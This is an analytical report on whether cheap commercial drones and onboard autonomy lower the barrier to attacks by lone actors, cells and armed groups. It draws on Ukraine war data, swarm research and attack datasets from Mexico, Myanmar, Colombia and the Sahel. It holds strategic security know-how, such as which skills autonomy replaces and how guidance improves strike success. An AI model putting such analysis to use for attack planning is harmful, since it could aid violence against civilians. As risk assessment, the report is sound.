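# Cheap autonomy and sensing: do they lower the barrier to small-group attacks, and how is the risk assessed?

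## What would it mean for cheap technology to lower the barrier to attack?

Over the past two decades drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board, have gone from specialised military equipment to something firms also sell to the public for uses such as filming weddings and inspecting crops. Insurgents, terrorist organisations and a few individuals have bought these commercial drones too, and analysts of terrorism often describe the result as a lower barrier to attack. Paterson and Khalil (2026) write in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute in Australia, that nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal can get a drone. Analysts in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) thought the jihadi movement was too fractured, 25 years after the September 11 attacks, to mount anything as sophisticated again, but they saw equal danger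 in advanced technology.

The barrier to entry is the money, skill, materials, organisation and secrecy that an actor needs before it can use a weapon. Because money is only one of these, whether cheap technology lowers the barrier depends on which of them was keeping people out. The answer may differ between a student in a flat and an insurgency with its own workshops.

### Sensing, navigation and autonomy

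*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a machine carries out a task by itself through a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Cameras and other instruments collect data, and software interprets it. Control software then decides what to do, either by following fixed if-then rules or by comparing several courses of action against a goal. A drone acts mostly by changing the speed of its motors. It navigates by applying this cycle to its position, estimating where it is, comparing that with where it should be, and correcting the difference.

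Autonomy is the degree to which a machine does a task without human control. SIPRI applies the term to individual functions rather than to whole machines. This is clearer because a machine may do only some tasks by itself. A hobbyist's drone, for example, may hold its position in gusty wind while a person makes every other decision. Calling the whole drone "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would leave out which tasks it does without human control.

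Some functions are much easier to automate than others. Software can model flight because the air is uncluttered and engineers understand the physics well, but a city street is harder because it has pedestrians, parked vans and weather. In 2017 SIPRI considered perception the main obstacle to using robots outside simple or controlled places, because software could recognise that a person was walking but not why. Machine vision has improved a great deal since, so that judgement is more dated than the functional scheme. SIPRI's point that autonomy is hard to track still holds, because autonomy depends mainly on software, which is much harder for a government to count than missiles.

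Very little of this machinery is built for a single purpose. A farmer checking crops, a film crew and a soldier looking for enemy positions all want a steady camera in a chosen place. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, use "dual-use" for technology with a benign main purpose and a potentially harmful second use that its developers did not intend. Export-control officials usually use the term more narrowly, for products with both civilian and military uses. The paper's examples include a software system for civilian robots that now has a military version, and a free flight-control program that Ukrainian manufacturers put into attack drones. Righetti and Boulanin think the falling price of commercial drones was the main thing that made Ukraine's improvisation possible, and that 3D printing and freely available software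 and hardware also helped.

Drones have substantial benign uses. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the United Nations counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, lists disaster surveys, the protection of civilians by peacekeepers and the delivery of vaccines to otherwise inaccessible places. Any measure that makes drones harder to get also hinders these uses.

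### What an attacker needs

An attack by drone has six requirements, and a fall in the price of the aircraft acts on them very unevenly.

| Requirement | What it involves | Direct effect of a lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting to attack, and choosing this method | None |
| Platform | Having an aircraft that works | Strong |
| Skill | Operating it reliably under pressure | Some, because practice and mistakes cost less |
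| Means of causing harm | Having a way to injure or destroy | Little or none |
| Secrecy | Preparing without anyone raising the alarm | None |
| Success against defences | Completing the attack despite protective measures | Limited |

UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research divide the process more coarsely into acquiring, arming and deploying a drone. They drew on interviews, a global consultation and a questionnaire to which 21 states gave usable answers. Buying drones commercially was one of the most common ways non-state groups obtained them. Few states reported seeing an armed drone, although several had seen attempts to arm them, and the most frequent use was surveillance. The sample is small and limited to what governments noticed, and some will have withheld information. Still, the gap between owning and arming drones is what one would expect if drones were easier to obtain than to arm.

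Cheap drones matter in proportion to the number of would-be attackers who were stopped by not having one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to carry out a drone attack, and that one in ten of those who can get a suitable aircraft can also meet every other requirement. If 90 of the 100 can already get an aircraft, nine succeed, and making aircraft free to everybody raises that to ten. If only ten can already get one, the same change raises the number of successes from one to ten.

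The binding constraint is the requirement that stops an actor who meets all the others. When that constraint is secrecy or skill, cheaper aircraft change little. The calculation assumes that newcomers are as capable as those who could get the aircraft before, which probably overstates the newcomers' ability. It also leaves out indirect effects that raise the risk. A person who can afford to crash several drones learns to fly, and a well-publicised successful attack abroad may give someone the idea.

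Attacks with many drones show that a group may be able to afford equipment it lacks the ability to use. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, in *Swarming Terror* (2022), observe that buying many drones is fairly easy, but flying them together requires either many trained pilots or software that coordinates the aircraft. They consider the first option difficult for small groups and close to impossible for a lone actor or small cell. Strictly, the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another without a person steering each one, though journalists and officials often use the word for any mass launch. Their companion journal article, *A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), treats the threat as a function of both motivation and capability, and counts a steep learning curve among the drawbacks for terrorists.

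Automation could flatten that curve. Its effect is easy to confuse with that of a lower price because the two tend to come in the same product. Halving a drone's price relaxes the platform requirement but leaves the drone just as hard to fly, whereas making it fly itself relaxes the skill requirement even if the price stays the same. Neither change supplies a means of causing harm.

### Who the attacker is

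A lone actor is one person who plans an attack without direction from an organisation. A small cell is a handful of people who plan together and hold no territory. An armed group is an organised non-state force, such as an insurgency or a drug cartel, with members, money and usually territory. A state-backed group is an armed group that also receives weapons, training or funds from a government. These categories are not always distinct (a cell may take instructions from an armed group abroad), but they differ enormously in resources.

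*Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) argues that a terrorist organisation adopts a new technology when it has both the intent and the capacity to do so. Capacity comes from technical staff, money, hardware, a safe place to experiment and people willing to teach. Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had a specialised drone unit and recruited people with science and engineering backgrounds. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that led the overthrow of the Assad government in 2024, had a unit that spent more than ten years on research, development and training. In late 2024, Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliate around Lake Chad. Dass ranks this sharing of knowledge as the most important outside influence on adoption.

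A lone actor has almost none of this, so a drone that transforms an insurgency may do little for one person. Paterson and Khalil regard the domestic threat as serious and growing, but they concede that extremists at home face higher hurdles and will not match what fighters do on a battlefield. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, sees rising intent among lone actors and small cells but notes that most of their drone plots have come to nothing. He expects any physical damage to be limited and thinks public panic might well exceed it. The potential for panic is a reason to take such plots seriously, separate from any expected rise in deaths.

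*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The leading case outside that region is Myanmar, which is also at war. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid adoption of drones by Myanmar's armed groups to commercial components, freely available knowledge, networks for sharing it and improvised production. Anyone with an internet connection can get the components and the knowledge, but the networks and workshops depend on a community that can cooperate without police interference, which a civil war provides.

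Insurgents and lone actors also work in different surroundings. Insurgents are under fire from an army that expects drones, while a lone actor in a peaceful country has to worry about police, informants and concerned relatives. Success in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of success in the other.

### More owners, more killers, more deaths

Three separate claims go under the heading of a lower barrier:

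1. More actors can obtain the technology.
2. More actors can use it to kill.
3. More people will be killed.

It is almost beyond dispute that more actors can obtain drones, and the credit-card remark in *The ungoverned sky* is a version of this claim. It does not follow that more of them can kill with one, because they must also meet the other five requirements. Righetti and Boulanin do make this stronger claim, writing that home-made mobile weapons are within the reach of any motivated individual or group. But in the same paper they warn that openly available work is not always easy to misuse and that even people with technical expertise may struggle to reuse poorly documented code, which is hard to square with that claim. Motivation and access to parts are only two of the requirements, and the failed plots suggest that people who have both can still fail.

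A wider set of capable actors also does not guarantee more deaths. Some of them will never attack. Others would have used a gun or a vehicle anyway, and switching to a drone may raise, lower or not change the death toll. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that the technology adds beyond what was already possible.

Deaths can also rise without any new attackers, if armed groups that already kill people become better at it. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) finds that the greater accessibility of drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that African governments will need layered defences in response. This finding is about the balance between governments and armed groups, and it would hold even if no lone actor ever built a working weapon.

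### From Aum Shinrikyo to Ukraine

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025), terrorism scholars at the American and Canadian military academies, use punctuated equilibrium, an idea from evolutionary biology, to describe the history of terrorist drone use. In punctuated equilibrium, a species hardly changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short one. They see a stable period of small experiments from the 1990s to 2014, a burst of change from 2014 to 2018 and a plateau from 2018 to 2024, and they expect the war in Ukraine to set off another burst.

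Discussions of this question usually start with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, or 14 counting a victim who died of her injuries in 2020. In 1993 or 1994 the cult bought two expensive remote-controlled helicopters, and its members crashed both. The helicopters were intended for photography, but the cult told the seller that it hoped to adapt them for crop-dusting. Many writers say that Aum meant to use them to spread chemical or biological agents. Scheu and Bleek, in *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, traced the dozens of citations behind this claim and found only one solid source, a book by Kaplan and Marshall, and two more that mention the aircraft but add nothing. It remains unclear how serious the plan was. If it was serious, then a wealthy organisation with a chemical weapons programme was able to buy the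 aircraft but failed to fly them without crashing.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, instead relied heavily on Iran, which supplied technology for its drone programme. The programme probably began soon after 1997. In 2004 Hezbollah flew a drone over northern Israel and back. It launched at least three more during the 2006 war, and Israeli forces shot them all down. Commercial prices had very little effect on the programme because the aircraft came from a state.

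From 2014 Islamic State used commercial drones for reconnaissance and propaganda films, and by 2016 it was attacking with them on a scale no earlier terrorist organisation had managed. Affordable drones made this possible without a state sponsor. But in those years Islamic State also governed territory, ran a central weapons bureaucracy and bought supplies through front companies, so its case cannot show what low prices alone would have done. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage credit the organisation and the territory as well as the technology.

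The plateau that followed is, if anything, better evidence of how much price matters. Commercial drones kept getting cheaper and easier to use, and more groups adopted them, especially affiliates of Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Africa. Yet methods mostly stayed where Islamic State had left them. The main exception was the Houthi movement in Yemen, which used drones with much longer range, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage attribute that mainly to Iranian support. If price were the main driver, it would be hard to explain why methods stood still while drones spread to new groups.

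Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to drone warfare between two states on an unprecedented scale. Both sides made heavy use of commercial drones and parts, and of FPV drones, which are small, fast drones that a pilot flies using a live view from an onboard camera. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage predict that terrorist organisations will copy these methods. The historical pattern behind their prediction, one burst between two plateaus, is weak evidence for a general rule and doesn't show when the next burst will come, but some early signs support them. Fibre-optic drones, which are controlled by cable rather than radio, first appeared in the Ukraine war, and Dass reports that several terrorist groups in the Sahel now use them. Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, and Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones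 are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) describe the same technology in Lebanon, where Hezbollah's growing use of it exposed a gap in Israel's defences. The technology has spread quickly, but so far among organisations that already had fighters, funds and a war to use it in.

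## What has become cheaper, and what does autonomy add?

Paterson and Khalil describe drones as becoming cheaper, smaller and easier to operate. The price is low largely because a small drone needs a camera, motion sensors, satellite positioning and a compact processor, all of which factories already make in enormous numbers for mobile phones. The ease of use comes mostly from software, and its effect is harder to measure than a price.

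### What the price figures cover

List prices from DJI, a Chinese company that Paterson and Khalil estimate has about 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market, give a rough idea of the change for private buyers. Its first Phantom cost a little under $700 in the United States in 2013 and came without a camera. The Neo, launched in 2024, cost $199 and came with a camera and software to follow its owner. The Neo is a much smaller aircraft, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. The clearer change is that the price of a cheap drone now includes the camera, sensors and computer, so their separate prices hardly matter to the buyer.

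The figures from Ukraine come from a different market. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers. One Ukrainian company told her that its guidance module, which combines a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100. The company makes the modules in series and works with dozens of drone manufacturers in wartime, so its price shows how cheap such equipment can be in mass production, but not what a member of the public would pay or whether anyone would sell to them.

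Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter on the war (Kryzhanivska, 2026). That averages roughly €3,300 per drone, but the figure covers both small FPV drones and long-range aircraft, so it isn't the price of either.

Low prices also help an army more than they help one person. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, observes that both sides in Ukraine chose to buy more cheap drones instead of paying for sturdier ones. They could accept heavy losses because they could replace the drones they lost. Someone who plans to fly one drone once benefits much less, though practice is cheaper for them too.

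### Degrees of automation

The table follows SIPRI in treating autonomy function by function, and runs from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Function | Human skill it replaces | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Making constant small corrections to stay level | Standard in consumer drones |
| Following a set route | Steering and finding the way | Common in consumer and military drones |
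| Tracking an object a person has chosen | Keeping the aircraft or camera on something that moves | In consumer products for filming, and in military use |
| Choosing an object | Searching, recognising and deciding | Some military use, of uncertain extent |
| Coordinating several machines | One pilot for each aircraft, and talk between pilots | Early combat use in small groups; full swarms still experimental |

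Stabilised flight is now so common that people rarely think of it as automation. FPV drones, the type most associated with the war in Ukraine, have much less of it, so they are harder to fly than the drones tourists buy. FPV pilots control tilt, turn and thrust by hand, with little room for error. DJI's Mavic steadies itself, which is why Ukrainian soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones".

Route-following automates the steering but not the planning. An operator of Ukrainian long-range drones said he received a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission from analysts whose names he did not know. His drone could fly parts of the route by itself, but he still handled most of the final approach. Someone with the same aircraft but no intelligence service behind them would not have such a plan.

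Consumer and military uses of drone autonomy are most similar in tracking. The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, with early uses that included following athletes, and later adapted it for armed forces. In Ukraine, tracking is used for last-mile guidance, in which a pilot flies to the area, finds a target and confirms it, and software then flies the final approach. The pilot no longer needs fast, precise control during the approach, which is the hardest part, but must still reach the area and recognise what is on the screen. Consumer tracking differs in that the drone is meant to keep its distance from the person it films.

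Software that chooses the target takes over a judgement as well as control of the drone's movement. CSIS concluded in early 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield and that drones with automated functions did not usually find, select and attack targets by themselves, but that conclusion now looks dated. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* cites a 2025 estimate by Ukrainian military analyst Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia was launching 50 drones a day that patrolled the front and found their own targets. The early December 2026 issue of Kryzhanivska's newsletter reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

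How often this happens is much less certain. Beskrestnov's number is one person's estimate, and a drone that can choose a target may still be attacking one that a person chose. People can also narrow the options in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that made the final selection itself but relied on a map drawn by a human.

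### How much assisted guidance helps

Bondar, also writing for CSIS, reports that assisted guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These figures are estimates from interviews. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, which lends them some support, but some of those interviewees make the product, and nobody ran a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without the software. Ukrainian forces also counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the intended point as a success, which is a fairly loose standard.

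CSIS says autonomy makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if the starting rate is 20 percent, but from 10 percent the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The starting rate depends heavily on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage only 30 to 50 percent. For those skilled pilots, reaching 70 to 80 percent with autonomy would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement. Less skilled pilots would therefore gain the most, as one would expect if the software substitutes for skill.

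CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is more or less the success-rate estimate in another form, so it adds little new information. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of drones per success is $1/p$, which is between 5 and 10 at the old success rates and between 1.25 and 1.43 at the new ones.

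Strikes in Ukraine fail because of poor piloting, radio jamming, moving targets and terrain that blocks signals, and guidance software helps with all of these. CSIS doesn't separate the effects, so its figures can't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing pilot skill, and there is little basis for applying them to a place with no front line.

A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, was less impressed. The pilot told Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped poorly with moving vehicles. One pilot's opinion doesn't outweigh the agreement among Bondar's interviewees, but it suggests that performance varies a good deal between products and tasks, which an average of 70 to 80 percent would not show.

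The training figures are ambiguous in a way that matters here. CSIS reports, partly from a conversation with a Ukrainian instructor, that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day, where they once needed extensive flight hours. Elsewhere in the study, the figure of under a day is for learning the autonomous functions themselves. Those are different things. A soldier might learn in a morning how to hand over control for the final approach and still need weeks of practice to fly an FPV drone that far. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, Pettyjohn said that the drones in use in Ukraine take significant training to operate effectively, and she counted this among the limits on how many an army can use. (How quickly members of armed groups learn is a separate matter, because they rarely have an army's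 instructors.)

AI-enhanced drones were also a small share of the total when CSIS took its figures. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had the new software. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces carried out what CSIS calls the first fully unmanned operation. It used dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of them remotely. Up to that point, drones in Ukraine had succeeded mostly because of trained pilots, so their record is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with better software.

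### Massed drones and swarms

Pettyjohn wrote in 2024 that drones in Ukraine had operated in "stacks rather than swarms". In a stack, each drone has its own operator, and the operators coordinate by talking, messaging or sharing a digital map. In a swarm, software on the drones coordinates them. A small group would therefore need about ten trained people who can work together to fly a stack of ten drones, but might need only one to fly a swarm of the same size.

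Many commentators said that both sides used swarms in the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, but the formations were pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ukraine's very damaging attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 used 117 drones but still relied heavily on human direction, according to an article in The Cipher Brief.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, set the strictest test for a swarm. They require the drones to maintain a shared picture of their surroundings and decide jointly what to do next, with no single controller whose loss would stop them. This excludes drone light shows, groups that follow a leader, and even a hundred drones under one operator. The difficulty lies in keeping many machines in agreement while some of them fail and the links between them break, so making each drone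 more intelligent would not produce a swarm. They had seen no true swarm anywhere by August 2025. Both run companies in this field, and Bates's company licenses the sort of software that they say is missing, so they have a reason to define a swarm strictly. Even so, their account of the technical problem is clear and doesn't depend on whose product solves it.

The evidence since then points to something in between. The Cipher Brief, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the same company's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The two numbers probably count different things, since software can "support" a mission that involves a single drone. Fink and Westlake develop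 such systems and are urging NATO to adopt them. They describe linked drones that exchange information and divide up tasks, with software helping to identify which drone is best placed to continue. One operator supervises several drones, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

That is more than a stack, because each drone no longer needs its own pilot. These small groups arguably already meet the basic definition of a swarm, but they fall short of what Pettyjohn described to The Cipher Brief, a group that changes its own plan to reach its objective with no human involved. In *Countering the Swarm*, a report on defences against drones, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) expected truly autonomous swarms "before long". A year later, well-funded buyers and makers were still working towards them. The US Air Force was looking for rapidly deployable swarms to guard its bases (Peck 2026, *US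 Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*). Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes a European system, still in flight trials, that lets one operator control a group of drones.

So Pettyjohn's distinction still held in 2026, although systems that fall between the two categories had begun to appear. These intermediate systems matter most for small groups. Kallenborn and colleagues' doubts about lone actors and small cells rested largely on the need for many trained pilots, and software that lets one person supervise five drones would weaken that argument well before anyone builds a true swarm. So far, the documented users of these systems are armed forces.

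### Using autonomy and building it

Paterson and Khalil write that advances in AI reduce the skill a drone operator needs, through assisted navigation and object recognition. But they also write that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing infrastructure and specialist knowledge. They expect extremists at home to find 3D printing more accessible than building their own autonomous systems, even though printing does less to transform what a drone can do.

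*Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) gives a more pessimistic view. It treats the software, hardware and expertise for a minimally functioning autonomous weapon as widely available and within reach of non-state actors who see a benefit in it, but describes such weapons as often fragile. Much of its disagreement with Paterson and Khalil is therefore about how reliable a weapon must be, since a device that works sometimes is far easier to build than one that works reliably. Free software narrows the gap, and Ukrainian engineers have used it to save time and money, but they also had combat footage, steady feedback from pilots and an army that kept trying the results. Of the obstacles Paterson and Khalil list, coding is probably the one that AI programming tools will reduce soonest, while testing still requires aircraft, space and repeated failure.

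Ready-made products remove the need to build, but only for the functions they contain. Anyone can buy a drone that steadies itself, follows a route and keeps a moving person in the picture, without knowing how it does so. The first three functions in the table therefore already take less skill, in the versions that manufacturers designed for filming and surveying. The guidance products that produced the Ukrainian success rates are different goods, which companies make for armed forces and drone manufacturers.

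Those military products are not always ready to use either. CSIS calls the hardware changes for last-mile guidance relatively simple, but one Ukrainian company's kit took several weeks to a month to integrate, and each new drone needed manual adjustment. Ukrainian companies also encrypt their software to slow Russian copying, and one widely used system requires a code before each mission so that whoever captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.

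However, these obstacles are less permanent than a lack of skill. Once one team solves the engineering problem, anyone who obtains the product benefits. The barrier then becomes access, which depends on who sells, gives away or loses the equipment. An armed group that has a state sponsor, or that fights an army equipped with such drones, can get them much more easily than a lone actor who can only order from a shop.

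## How widely have armed groups adopted drones, and with what harm?

Hundreds of armed groups have used drones in attacks since 2020, and most of the attacks for which figures exist killed nobody. Researchers compile these figures from news reports, official statements and social media, and for some countries their totals differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The main datasets

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) covers 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state actors between 2006 and 2023, collected from news alerts, weekly searches, existing databases and, later, social media posts. About 91 percent took place in the Middle East and North Africa. The Houthis carried out 431 and Islamic State 257, together 61 percent of the total. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, carried out 54 percent. The dataset includes military drones from state sponsors as well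 as commercial ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of cheap consumer drones alone.

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. In 2025, such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries.

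ACLED describes the rise since 2020 as exponential, but the number of groups taking up drones each year may have fallen. Excluding the 58 newcomers in the final year leaves 411 groups over the four earlier years, or about 100 a year. Some of those 411 had probably used drones before the period began, but the average would fall to 58 newcomers a year only if around 180 of them had.

*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single country. The researchers found 221 incidents, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). They work with NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

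| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugstvedt | 2006–2023 | Attacks with armed drones by non-state actors | News, social media, existing databases | 1,122 attacks |
| ACLED | Five years to 2025 | Non-state groups that attacked with a drone at least once | Media, official and local reports | 469 groups |
| Doctor and colleagues | 2021–2025 | Armed drone incidents in Mexico by cartels and other criminal groups | Public information, including ACLED data | 221 incidents |

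Another dataset, the Violent Nonstate Actors Innovation and Adoption dataset, is meant more to explain adoption than to total it. Swed (2019), in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, describes the project behind it, in which he and Kerry Chávez use open sources to record which groups use drones and under what conditions. They maintain the dataset at Texas Tech University. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, Chávez and Swed write that only groups with relatively high capacity used drones at first, and that a much broader range took them up from around 2013, as commercial models improved. DJI released its first Phantom that year, which fits the view that consumer products widened access. But wider access did not lead every group to adopt drones. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, the same two researchers still find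 wide variation in which groups do so, despite the technology's obvious value.

### Myanmar and Mexico

Myanmar shows how much regional counts of drone attacks depend on the dataset. Groups resisting the 2021 military coup first used drones in December of that year. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups since then, at over 600 locations. Haugstvedt counts 27 attacks in Myanmar up to the end of 2023. The periods differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

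The share of the Middle East and North Africa is therefore probably lower than 91 percent. If only a quarter of the Myanmar events, or 525, had happened by the end of 2023, and these replaced Haugstvedt's 27, the share would fall to 63 percent. This is an illustration rather than a better estimate, because the Middle Eastern total might also rise under ACLED's method.

Myanmar is also a rare case in which armed groups' drone use has declined. It fell as the army jammed more of the resistance groups' drones and disrupted their supplies. ACLED reports that the cost of most drones has also doubled since 2023. The higher price may have contributed to the decline, but its separate effect is unclear because it rose at the same time as the jamming.

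The estimates for Mexico are even further apart. Haugstvedt counts 22 attacks up to 2023, while Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* gives 260 for 2023 alone. Part of the difference arises because Haugstvedt included only attacks whose date, place and target he could verify. Mexican officials had reported many more, but without details. Doctor and colleagues found 221 incidents over five years, which falls between the two estimates.

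Most of the Mexican attacks struck civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs, according to Small Wars Journal, though attacks on police and soldiers seem to be increasing. Drone attacks are most frequent in the states of Michoacán and Guerrero but have spread in recent years, including to areas near the US border. In 136 of the 221 incidents, nobody has identified the group responsible.

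### Colombia

Colombia's ombudsman's office counted 121 drone attacks from January to May 2026, up from 49 in the same months of 2025, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) reports that security forces were the main target, but civilians made up a third of the people hit. Libreta de Apuntes' *En 2026, van 145 heridos y 21 fallecidos por ataques con drones* (2026) gives the same totals for the same months but attributes them to the United Nations. The matching figures almost certainly come from a single count, so they are not independent confirmation.

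Figures for later in the year are higher. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) gives 318 attacks by 1 October. Sky News Arabia cites a defence ministry document that lists 358 since the start of the year, and Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) gives the same number for January to November. The ombudsman's count averages 0.8 attacks a day, and the October figure averages nearly 1.2. Attacks may have increased after May, or the ombudsman may define an attack more narrowly. An increase would fit the report in Semana's *Más de 120 ataques con drones con explosivos ha recibido el Ejército* (2026) that the army alone faced more than 120 attacks in the three months before December.

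One non-governmental organisation expects up to 140 more drone attacks in Colombia over the next three months, according to El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026). The article reports a current pace of one attack every 20 hours, mostly in the regions of Cauca and Catatumbo. That pace would produce about 108 attacks in 90 days, so reaching 140 would require an increase of around 30 percent.

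### The Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin

Armed groups in nine African countries had acquired and used drones by April 2025, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*. The most active is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, it dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia, but neither exploded. It had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, according to unpublished ACLED data in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026). Together, JNIM, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) and the FLA's predecessors had carried out 235 by then, across four countries. The FLA is a separatist movement in Mali that says Ukrainians trained its fighters.

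Much of this seems recent. ADF Magazine, which the US military publishes for African armed forces, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024, and attributes more than half to JNIM and the FLA. But The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) put JNIM's total alone above 100 by March 2026. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless the sources define an attack differently, so the size of the increase in 2026 remains uncertain.

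The numbers are much smaller around Lake Chad. Corey-Boulet and colleagues report 15 drone attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) since 2024. A BBC report carried by Class FM, *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, gives an earlier figure of ten for ISWAP and about ten for Islamic State's affiliate in the Sahel.

### How many people the attacks kill

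In Mexico, 27 of the 221 incidents were fatal and 77 people died. That gives

$$\frac{27}{221} \approx 12\% \text{ fatal}, \qquad \frac{77}{221} \approx 0.35 \text{ deaths per incident}.$$

About one incident in eight killed anyone, and those that did killed just under three people on average.

The same division is possible for three other sets of figures: the Colombian ombudsman's, ACLED's on drone strikes by Myanmar's army, and Haugstvedt's on non-state actors worldwide. Myanmar's army is a state force, but it uses modified commercial drones alongside military ones.

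| Attackers and period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups in Mexico, 2021–2025 | 221 | 77 | 0.35 |
| Armed groups in Colombia, January–May 2026 | 121 | 21 | 0.17 |
| Myanmar's army, to mid-2025 | Over 570 | At least 191 | About 0.34 |
| Non-state actors worldwide, 2006–2023 | 623 | 494 | 0.79 |
| The same, without two attacks that also involved missiles | 621 | 294 | 0.47 |

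The worldwide rows cover only the attacks for which Haugstvedt could find a death toll. Two of these attacks, on a Yemeni army camp in 2020 and a Syrian military college in 2023, together killed at least 200 people, and the attackers fired missiles as well as drones. Many of the other attacks also involved rockets or missiles, so even the average of 0.47 overstates the deaths caused by drones alone. If the 499 attacks without a known toll killed nobody, the average falls to 0.26.

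Attacks killed fewer than 0.5 people on average in Mexico, Colombia and Myanmar, and worldwide if the two missile attacks are excluded. Because every fatal attack kills at least one person, more than half of the attacks in each case killed nobody.

The Mexican rate may still be too high, because journalists are more likely to hear of an attack that kills someone than of one that damages a roof. If there had been 260 attacks every year from 2021 to 2025, the number Armament Research Services reports for 2023, and no deaths had been missed, the rate would be 77 deaths in 1,300 attacks, or 0.06 per attack. The share of fatal incidents would fall from 12 to 2 percent.

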